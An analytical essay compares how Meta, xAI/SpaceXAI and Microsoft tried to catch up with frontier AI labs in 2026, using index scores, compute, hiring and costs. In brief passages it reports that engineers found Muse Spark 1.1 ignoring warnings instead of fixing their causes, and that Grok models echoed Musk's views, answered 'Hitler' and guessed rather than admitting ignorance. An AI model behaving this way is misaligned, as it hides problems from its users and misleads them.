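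Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's model 52 points on the Intelligence Index, which put it fourth, after models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Llama 4 models Maverick and Scout score 18 and 13. Part of that jump comes from Muse Spark working through a problem before answering, which the Llama 4 models did not do. Meta's own best figures also used more compute than the independent test. Meta reported 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, with several copies of the model working in parallel, while Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% for the ordinary version.

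Kan and colleagues were less impressed, writing that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. The composite scores are closer than that suggests. Kimi K2.6 had 54 points at the end of May, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 51.5 a week later in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). Still, Meta's lab had about as much computing power as all Chinese companies combined, so roughly matching two of them was a modest return on its spending.

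Meta then released new versions quickly. The table shows Meta's best publicly available model at each date, with the leader's score on the same version of the index. The index changed several times over this period, so scores in different rows are not always comparable.

| Meta model | Release | Months after the Scale AI deal | Meta's score | Leader's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 10 | 52 | 57 | 5 |
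| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 13 | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 14 | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | 15 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October 2026 | 16 | 56 | 58 | 2 |

Meta appears to have fallen further behind between April and July, in large part because the test became harder. GPT-5.4 led Muse Spark by five points in April and by eight, 51 to 43, on the version of the index in use in July. Muse Spark 1.1 also scored 51 on the July version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), so by July Meta had caught up with an OpenAI model from March, a lag of about four months.

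Meta was also one of several labs rising at once. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counts six labs, including SpaceXAI, with a model above 50 in mid-July, up from two in early June.

Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August and scored 54, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. The September release, 1.3, was the first that Meta presented as level with the leaders. *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Wang's claim that it was competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of every Chinese model. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the public version scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, five points below Fable 5.1 and one above the Chinese model GLM-5.3. A stronger setting, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. Wang was therefore roughly right about OpenAI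 and the Chinese labs, but generous to Meta about Anthropic. The first results for GPT-6 Astra appeared within a day and made his comparison with OpenAI out of date.

On October 12 Meta released two larger models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that this new class of model "brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Wang called the models "true frontier models" in an interview with Fried (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

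This time the independent score came close to supporting them. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three points above GPT-6 Astra. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. Sixteen months after the Scale AI deal, Meta was ahead of OpenAI and Google on this index.

### Two weeks later

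The position lasted fifteen days. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI took the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Muse Wonder Full therefore scored 50 at most, which put it at least seven points behind Astra, a model it had led by three. The cheaper Muse Wonder scores 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

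Harder questions can widen the gap between two models, but they don't normally reverse their ranking, so a reversal suggests that the index now tests different things. Version 5 dropped SciCode, a scientific programming test on which Muse Spark 1.1 had ranked third of all models. It also dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work that had accounted for much of the improvement from one Muse Spark version to the next.

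Meta's results seem to reflect more than training for the old tests. Two days after Muse Spark 1.3 came out, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private questions, and Meta still ranked third. On version 5, Muse Wonder Full has the best score of any model on GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long documents. Muse Wonder scores about 68% on the private AutomationBench-AA, level with Astra. Meta's models seem to be very good at office work and considerably weaker elsewhere, and the mid-October index happened to favor those strengths.

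Meta had anticipated the complaint. Its *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares performance on the kinds of task the company targeted in post-training with performance on kinds it did not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. But the comparison includes only Meta's models, so Muse Wonder Full may well handle such tasks better than its predecessor and still handle them worse than Claude or GPT-6.

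Meta's position looks even weaker on cost. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per task on version 5. Astra scores 13 points more for $6.24, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27. Meta is much more competitive among small models. Muse Ember, released in November, scores 36 for $0.14 a task, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.41 for the same score.

### The slope and the level

Kan and colleagues argued in July that critics should judge Meta by how fast it improved, because a company that rebuilds its whole team will start low. They thought Meta could pass Google within six months but did not expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year, even if things went well.

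Meta cut its gap with the leader from nine points to five in about eight weeks. On the scale in use on September 2, its public models scored 53 in July, 57 in August and 61 in September, while the leader's score rose from 62 to 66 between July and September. If both trends had continued, Meta would have drawn level in November. It had passed Google by early September and was still three points ahead of Google when Muse Wonder Full came out.

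Then version 5 arrived, and by mid-November Google's best model scored 61, while Meta's scored at most 50 on the same scale. The weakness in the argument is that it relies on how fast index scores rise. A lab that works on the skills in an index will raise its score faster than it improves in general, and outsiders can't tell the two kinds of progress apart until someone changes the test.

The cost to users also rose, from about $0.26 per task on the index for version 1.1 to $0.55 for version 1.3, partly because the newer model read much more text during long tasks. This was a reasonable trade, since Meta was still the cheapest at its level of performance, but some of the improvement came from letting the model do more work on each problem.

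Kan and colleagues also said they would lose confidence if Meta signed a long-term deal to sell computing power that it could not reclaim, closed its new training-data group, or let top researchers leave. Tulloch was the first person on their list of notable recent hires, and he left two months later. One departure does not settle the matter, particularly since Google's experience suggests that a lab can lose better-known people and still improve.

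In mid-October, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, asked in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) whether Meta now belonged in a first tier with OpenAI and Anthropic or a second with Google and xAI. On that week's benchmarks he placed Muse Wonder behind only Opus 5.5 and about level with Astra and Argon, which would have justified the first tier. On the November scores, Meta belonged in the second tier, below Google. Zuckerberg's claim is false if "frontier" strictly means the top of the index, since no Meta model has ever led it. In the looser sense of being within a few points of the best, the claim was true for two weeks on one mix of tests.

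### Whether money buys post-training

Williams raised the most specific doubt about Meta in April, in Timothy Lee's newsletter *Understanding AI*. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had a subtle skill at instilling resourcefulness and judgment in post-training, and he suspected that Muse Spark's scores overstated its usefulness. He was not sure Zuckerberg could build a team with that skill at any price. He also made the testable prediction that Meta's habit of managing by metrics would help it catch up but would be a poor guide once it got close.

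A good deal of evidence indicates that money can buy part of post-training. Reinforcement learning needs tasks, each with a simulated workplace, tools for the model to use and a reliable way to grade the result. Specialist firms sell these, and Kan and colleagues report that leading labs pay $5,000 or more for one decent coding task. In late May 2026, Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to make such tasks full time. If each made one good task a week, the pace that the data company Mechanize expects of its own engineers, their output would be worth about $15 million a week at $5,000 a task.

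Meta also began recording its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. The recordings show how people do office work, which helps in writing and grading realistic tasks. After employees objected, Meta strengthened the privacy rules and let them pause the tracker for half an hour at a time.

The models did improve at this kind of work. On GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their finished work in pairs, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1371 in July and version 1.2 scored 1631 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 260-point lead means winning about four out of five comparisons. In April, *Life After Llama*, a review of the first model, had listed coding and agentic work as the model's weak points, and Meta had admitted as much. Meta's spending therefore bought a real improvement in its main weakness within four months.

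Meta may have bought something narrower than Williams had in mind. When SemiAnalysis staff tried Muse Spark 1.1 on their own work, some engineers found that it ignored warnings instead of fixing their causes and misused the file-editing tool. Although SemiAnalysis was broadly optimistic about Meta, it moved none of its work to the model.

Williams's prediction has held up well so far. Meta closed most of the gap on the tests it could see, then fell back when the tests changed, as one would expect of a team that is good at improving whatever it measures. This doesn't prove that the missing skill can't be bought. Many of Meta's researchers came from labs that have it, and most had been at Meta for little more than a year. By July, Anthropic's engineers had been writing their own coding tasks for over a year, while Meta's new data group was about six weeks old. Meta's shorter time on the problem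 could explain the difference as well as talent does, and its next large model will be better evidence than anything available now.

### People or chips

It is impossible to tell from Meta's case how much of the recovery came from the new staff. Meta changed its researchers, computing power and training data within about a year, and every Muse model was built with all three changes in place.

Meta also greatly expanded its computing power. It said in July that its AI-related investments could reach $145 billion in 2026. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, an Ohio cluster of 27 data centers on six campuses, one of which is at least 75 kilometers from the rest. Distance matters because chips that pretrain a model together have to exchange results constantly, and signals between distant sites take too long even at the speed of light. Meta can pretrain within one region and spread reinforcement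 learning, which needs less constant communication, across the others. Kan and colleagues projected that by the end of 2026 Meta would have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic, counting the chips that run Meta's ads and recommendations.

Llama 4 is the best evidence that chips alone were not enough. Meta was already one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips when it built those models, and they were poor. There is no matching case of the new team working with the old hardware. The closest is the claim that Muse Spark needs a tenth of the compute for the same result, since that gain would come from better methods rather than better hardware. But methods improved across the industry in the year after Llama 4, so Meta would probably have made some of this gain with the staff it already had.

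The two causes also reinforced each other. Researchers prefer to work where they can run large experiments, so Meta's chips helped it hire. Some of the hires, such as the managers from OpenAI's computing team, were brought in to get more chips running. A firm that copied only the salaries or only the data centers should not expect Meta's results.

### Customers

There is much less evidence that people choose Meta's models than that the models score well. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta had no paid service for developers until July 2026, when it opened one with Muse Spark 1.1. It added a coding product, Muse Code, in August and a personal agent app, Muse, in September. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* quotes praise from early customers, including the coding companies Replit and Cline, but Meta chose which ones to quote.

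Meta was still relying heavily on Gemini when Google rationed its access in June, two months after Muse Spark came out. In August, a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leading labs in both model performance and development (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*).

The open-weight release in mid-October may find users more easily. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Lambert thinks it is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. He ranks it well ahead of other American open models but behind the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He has found that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. The license could deter some companies, though. Any firm with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta to use the model in its products. The restrictions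 also cover the model's output, which makes it legally risky to train other models on that output.

Meta can also put its models in front of the more than 3.6 billion people who use its apps every day. That gives it more reach than any specialist lab, but people who open Instagram have not chosen Muse over Claude or ChatGPT. Subscriptions to Muse Code and the Muse app will be a better measure of whether people prefer Muse, because subscribers can easily switch to a competitor. Both products are only a few months old, and for now advertising pays for nearly all of Meta's AI work.

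## xAI, a new lab built around large data centers

Google and Meta already employed large teams of AI researchers when they set out to catch up with OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had no models, code or data centers when he incorporated it in March 2023, a month after Google announced Bard. xAI is the closest thing to a clean test of whether a firm can start with money, buy a very large number of chips and reach the frontier.

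xAI is an imperfect test case because it had expertise from the start. Musk recruited eleven co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Igor Babuschkin had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Jimmy Ba had co-invented Adam, a widely used procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. At Microsoft, Greg Yang had helped work out how to choose training settings on a small model and apply them to a much larger one, knowledge that labs otherwise gain from expensive failures.

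xAI's first models were well behind those of the leading labs. Grok-1 appeared in November 2023 and scored 73% on the MMLU exam in xAI's own tests, a little above GPT-3.5, the model used in the original ChatGPT. Grok-2 scored 87.5% in August 2024, roughly level with GPT-4, which had come out 17 months earlier.

### Colossus

xAI rented its chips at first. In 2024 it gave up on a larger rental deal with Oracle and turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus. By xAI's account, it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there 122 days after work began, and it doubled that number in another 92 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a project of that size would normally take years.

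xAI moved quickly partly because it brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for the electricity grid. Environmental groups complained that it ran many of them without air-pollution permits. The county health department approved permits for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after Colossus started up.

xAI also raised $42 billion in under two years: $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December, $10 billion in July 2025 (half of it debt) and $20 billion in January 2026. The company had little revenue and was reportedly using up about $1 billion a month by mid-2025.

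Even so, xAI never had the most compute. It began a second, larger Memphis site in 2025, but at the end of that year it had only about a third as much compute as OpenAI. Its advantages were that it quickly got a very large number of chips working together in one place and had few customers to share them with.

### Grok 4 and the move to reinforcement learning

Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to xAI. It immediately ranked first in LMArena's user votes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access to Grok 3, judged it about as good as o1-pro, OpenAI's strongest product, released in December. If he was right, xAI had cut its lag from 17 months to between two and three months.

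xAI's own chart was more flattering than that. It showed Grok 3's most common answer over 64 attempts at each mathematics problem beside single-attempt scores for OpenAI's o3-mini. On single attempts, Grok 3 scored lower than o3-mini at its highest setting.

Before Grok 4, released in July 2025, labs used most of their training compute on pretraining and comparatively little on reinforcement learning. xAI says it kept Grok 4's pretraining compute at about the Grok 3 level and increased reinforcement learning compute tenfold, so that the two stages used similar amounts. To make use of the added compute, xAI had to extend its collection of automatically checkable problems from mathematics and coding to other subjects.

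Grok 4 scored 73 on the then-current Intelligence Index, three points ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported the first-place ranking. Grok 4 also scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with hidden questions, nearly double the previous best for a commercial model. This suggests that its performance did not depend only on questions xAI could have practiced. xAI took 28 months to lead the index, and did so four months before Google, which had started with far more resources.

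The extra training helped less in other areas. Musk was still promising a coding tool at the launch. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* describes users finding that the model searched for Musk's posts when they asked its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. When they asked for its surname and nothing else, it consistently replied "Hitler". Reinforcement learning on checkable problems does nothing to prevent such answers, and a business choosing a supplier would care more about them than about three points on an index.

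OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly passed Grok 4 on August 7, 2025, four weeks after its launch.

### The founders leave and SpaceX takes over

Babuschkin left the same month to start an investment firm. Ba and another co-founder, Tony Wu, quit in February 2026, and by the end of March all eleven co-founders had reportedly left. Musk said that month that xAI had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

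xAI's models had also slipped from first place to a distant second tier in nine months. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on April 30 that Grok 4.3 was much better at office tasks than its predecessor and cost about 20% less to test. But on the scale in use by July, Grok 4.3 scores 38, at least 16 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month as Grok 4.3.

Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, in February. The deal valued the lab at $250 billion, and xAI was no longer a startup that had to persuade investors every few months. SpaceX then went public in June and raised $85.7 billion, according to *SpaceX Plans to Acquire AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60B* (Bowden, 2026). The lab became SpaceXAI, and by October it was using the name SpaceX Super Intelligence.

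### Why SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models, which for most of Cursor's history came mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the arrangement as part of an effort to catch up in coding tools. On June 16, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a deal to buy Cursor with stock (Nusca, 2026). The purchase closed by mid-August, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026).

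The price was over 40% more than everything xAI had raised from private investors since May 2024. Stock that has just risen is easier to spend than cash, so the figure probably overstates the sacrifice. Still, the price suggests Musk thought the lab lacked coding data and users, since SpaceX already had the chips. Cursor's users constantly accept, correct or reject a model's suggestions, and a lab can turn records of this into training tasks for coding agents. The users are also a ready market for Grok.

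The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in early July, before the purchase closed (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put it 16 points above Grok 4.3. As a coding agent, it did about as well as GPT-5.5 and cost $2.49 a task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.5 also had 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from Cursor and how much from size. The model also showed a typical side effect of greater size. It answered more factual questions correctly, 52% against 35%, but when it didn't know an answer it guessed 54% of the time, up from 25%.

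Fourth place didn't last long. Within eight days OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had all passed Grok 4.5.

xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, the same week that Meta, which was also making a comeback, released new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 61 points on its index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 63, and Claude Fable 5, at 62. Of the seven points it gained over Grok 4.5, five were a real improvement and two came from a change to the index, which also raised Sol's score.

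| Model | Release | Index score | Leader's score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 73 | 73 (Grok 4 itself) | None |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 38 | At least 54 | At least a month, probably much longer |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 54 | 60 | Two to three months |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 61 | 63 | At least five weeks |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | 50 at most | 58 | GPT-6 Astra's score still unmatched after nearly eight weeks |

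As with Meta's scores, only the gap within a row means much. The last row uses the October scale.

### Musk's forecast for Grok 4.7

In the week Grok 4.6 launched, Musk said the next version would arrive in three to four weeks and would "exceed all current models" after more training on SpaceX's own data, according to Axios. Grok 4.7 came out on September 21, about ten days after that window ended.

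SpaceXAI's own test results contradict the forecast. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) compares Grok 4.7 with two rivals on seven tests. It beats Claude Fable 5.1 on three, including those for legal work and electrical engineering, and loses on four. Its widest loss is on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scores 38.0% to Fable's 57.9%.

Fable 5.1 arguably wasn't a "current" model in mid-August, but GPT-5.6 Sol was. Grok 4.7 beats Sol on five tests but trails it on a software engineering test and a medical one. That is a good result against a model ten weeks older, and Grok's output price is less than a third of Sol's. But it isn't what Musk promised, and the launch page claims only that the model is "highly competitive in its class".

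SpaceXAI was within two points of first place in August, but when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index in October, Grok 4.7 was at least eight points behind the leader. Like Meta's best model, it ranked no higher than Gemini 4 Argon, so it scored 50 at most. The top scores rose again in November.

### Whether the scores overstated Grok

John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Axios in August that he "wouldn't say they've caught up" with OpenAI or Anthropic. Forkast argued at the time that Grok 4.6's composite score hid weaker results in pure coding. It also criticized SpaceXAI for releasing a second model in a row without a model card, the developer's description of a model's testing and limits.

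The Terminal-Bench results support the point about coding. In August Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% on version 2.1 of the test, in line with the leading models. On the much harder version 4.0, it scored 20.3% in SpaceXAI's own table, just over half of Sol's 37.3%, a gap that did not show up on the easier version. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* now gives the model 31 on a revised index and rates it below average in intelligence for its price.

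Not all private tests fit that pattern. AA-Briefcase gives models projects that would take an office worker weeks, using files and tasks that developers can't see. Grok 4.6 did about as well on it as Claude Fable 5, and used about half as many steps and a quarter as much text as Claude Opus 5. In late October, Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.7 at 1638 on this test, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which had just taken first place on the whole index. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led by a large margin with 1812. So the Grok models really are good at long office tasks, which the August index weighted heavily.

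There is little evidence that customers choose Grok. SpaceXSI's *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) reports more than 130 companies in the early phase of its partner program, but these companies sell or install products built around Grok, and the announcement gives no number of paying users. Price may help Grok attract customers, since Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens (words or pieces of words), a fifth of what Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1.

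Cursor, valued at $60 billion, gives SpaceXAI a large group of professional users, but they signed up before it was a Grok product. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company renamed it Grok Build on November 30 and kept the agent software that had made it popular. According to *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026), developers had liked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used, and competitors decide whether it can keep offering their models. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew theirs, SpaceXAI would quickly find out how many users wanted Grok.

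### Chips and the people who first used them

Buying compute seems to have worked very well for xAI in its first two years. Between August 2024 and July 2025, the lab cut its lag from 17 months to zero as it went from renting chips to owning 200,000. No other late entrant rose so far so quickly in that period.

xAI had more chips in April 2026 than in July 2025, but its models were much further behind the leading models. Chips alone evidently don't keep a lab near the top. However, OpenAI had a larger stock of chips that was also growing quickly, so xAI may have been outspent.

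The founders' departures could also explain the slump, and the dates fit about equally well. Most of the eleven left between the summer of 2025 and the following March, just as the models slipped. The recovery in July and August 2026 happened without any of them, which suggests that a lab can replace even its founding researchers if it has the money. But SpaceXAI kept their code and whatever they had learned about training on Colossus. It also had Cursor's engineers and a model three times the size.

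The founders matter most to anyone hoping to copy xAI. Musk could recruit people who had already trained large models because he was famous, could raise billions and offered them shares in a new company. They already knew how to use 100,000 chips when the chips arrived. xAI's record doesn't show how a less experienced team would have done with the same data center.

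## Microsoft's in-house MAI models

Microsoft was in less of a hurry than Google, Meta or xAI because it could already sell models from OpenAI, the leader. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019, and OpenAI's models ran on its Azure cloud and powered its assistant, Copilot. For years their contract limited the models Microsoft could build itself, but it also gave Microsoft access to technology that was unavailable to other entrants.

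### The Inflection deal and the OpenAI contract

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. It also hired most of the roughly 70 employees of his startup, Inflection AI, who had already trained a large model together. Reuters reported that Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Google reportedly paid about four times as much five months later in the deal that brought back Noam Shazeer. Less than two weeks before the Microsoft deal, Inflection had said that its newest model came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Suleyman made a very similar claim at Microsoft in 2026.

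Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept the new team from training the largest model it could afford. According to Suleyman, the agreement barred Microsoft until 2030 from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, on its own. Fortune reported that it also capped the compute Microsoft could put into a model. Microsoft could still build small models and adapt other companies' large ones. One early product, MAI-DS-R1, was a retrained version of a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026). In April 2025 Suleyman presented trailing the frontier as a strategy, telling CNBC that it was cheaper to build models three to six months behind, but the agreement left him little choice.

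In August 2025, Microsoft AI first released a large language model it had trained from scratch, MAI-1-preview. Lockwood reports that Microsoft used about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips to train it, when xAI had 200,000 chips in Memphis. The model entered LMArena's text ranking in 13th place, behind models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Seventeen months after the Inflection deal, Microsoft was clearly not competitive with the leading labs, although the cap on compute makes this a poor test of the team's ability.

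Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on October 28, 2025, allowing Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI, its models must still stay below a compute threshold, which the companies set well above the size of the leading systems of the time. On November 6, Microsoft announced a "superintelligence" team under Suleyman.

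### Hiring from an open research lab

Microsoft recruited more quietly than Meta. In the first half of 2025 it hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind, though one of the most senior, Amar Subramanya, left for Apple after about five months. In March 2026 Microsoft formed a new team to run Copilot and reassigned Suleyman to work only on models.

Microsoft's most important recruit that year was Ali Farhadi, the former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit lab in Seattle. According to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), he now leads the superintelligence team and describes its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Microsoft also hired several of his former colleagues. The Allen Institute is best known for OLMo, a family of language models whose training data and code it publishes in full. People who built OLMo know how to get a lot out of a modest budget but had never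 trained a frontier model. Meta, by contrast, hired mostly from OpenAI.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft launched its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, at its Build conference on June 2, 2026. The model has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. According to labindex, Microsoft trained the underlying base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens of text. The training used 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s. That is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, only a third more than Microsoft used for MAI-1-preview.

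jianyuh (2026) reports scores of 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, and 97.0% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition. On the first of these, Microsoft's own tests show it competitive with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so Microsoft was about four months behind on one coding test.

Microsoft's main selling point for MAI-Thinking-1 is that it did not distill the model from any other company's. Bouchard notes that Microsoft used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to filter such text out of what it collected. In later stages, Microsoft did train the model on outputs from its own models, so the claim covers only other companies' models. Finding and checking human writing is slow and expensive, and companies worried about copyright may well pay for a model trained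 this way. Avoiding distillation from other companies also means that copying a leader's answers doesn't explain how good the model is.

The models soon reached Microsoft's products, mostly in small roles. In July Microsoft began sending some tasks in its apps to MAI models where they were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular region. Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot traffic. The Stack suggested that Microsoft also wanted in-house models to avoid replacing a difficult dependence on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic.

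Microsoft's best evidence from users is in programming. In June, Microsoft added MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small model with 5 billion parameters, to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that millions of developers have used it and that they accept its code about 10% more often than code from GPT-5.4 Mini or Claude Haiku 4.5. This is better evidence than a benchmark score because the developers were doing their own work. But both rivals are small, cheap models, and Haiku 4.5 was eight months old in June. Microsoft had also trained its model inside the Copilot software where the comparison took place.

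### How Microsoft trained MAI-Base-2

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining MAI-Base-2, a much larger base model. The run took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 GB200 chips (Le Monde Informatique, *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*).

| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 35 billion | 80 billion |
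| Share of parameters used per token | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| GB200 chips | 8,192 | 16,000 |

Both are mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. MAI-Base-1 has 512 experts in such a layer and uses eight for each token. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge while doing only as much arithmetic per token as a far smaller ordinary network, in which every token passes through every parameter.

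These savings are hard to realize in practice. The experts are on different chips, and the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another, so some chips wait while others finish. Microsoft improved its memory use and the way it divided work among experts. This raised its mixture-of-experts layers from 24% to 35% of the chips' theoretical speed, so the same hardware does almost 50% more useful work in those layers. The improvement made it practical to use mixture-of-experts in every layer, whereas MAI-Base-1 had alternated those layers with ordinary ones.

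Microsoft also changed its optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters after each batch of text, to Muon, which independent researchers published in 2024. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole grid of parameters at once and evens out the adjustment, so that a few dominant patterns don't crowd out the rest. A model trained with Muon tends to learn more from the same amount of arithmetic. But Muon needs the whole grid, which a large training run splits across many chips, so Microsoft had to adapt it to limit the data passed between them.

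By Microsoft's measurements, MAI-Base-2 is 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1. It also needed 4.2 to 12.3 times fewer arithmetic operations than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, to reach similar results. This second gain must come from the model's design, data and training method rather than from better use of the chips, because a count of operations doesn't depend on how quickly the hardware does them.

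The size of the advantage depends on the test, and Suleyman used the top of the range when he told staff that the model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September by Magic, a much smaller company, had already reported matching the same DeepSeek model with about 50 times fewer operations, at a cost of around $500,000. Unless Magic was far ahead of Microsoft, beating DeepSeek's base model on this kind of measure is fairly weak evidence of how close a lab is to OpenAI.

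### A quarter of OpenAI's compute

Suleyman made a stronger claim at a staff meeting on the day of the announcement. He said Microsoft's new base model outperformed Spud, the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and took a quarter of the compute to train. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, adds that Microsoft had compared the two privately, using what it knew about OpenAI's models.

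A comparison of base models measures how well each model predicts text it has not seen, though it is easily misread as a comparison of products. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that a tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.69.

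On November 22, five weeks after the staff meeting, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that all labs should report this measure, and OpenAI published its own results. Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's scores on OpenAI's test, and Faisal (2026) reported them in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*. The last column of the table converts each score into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token.

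| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more |
| An OpenAI model behind recent mathematics results | About 0.76 | 47% |

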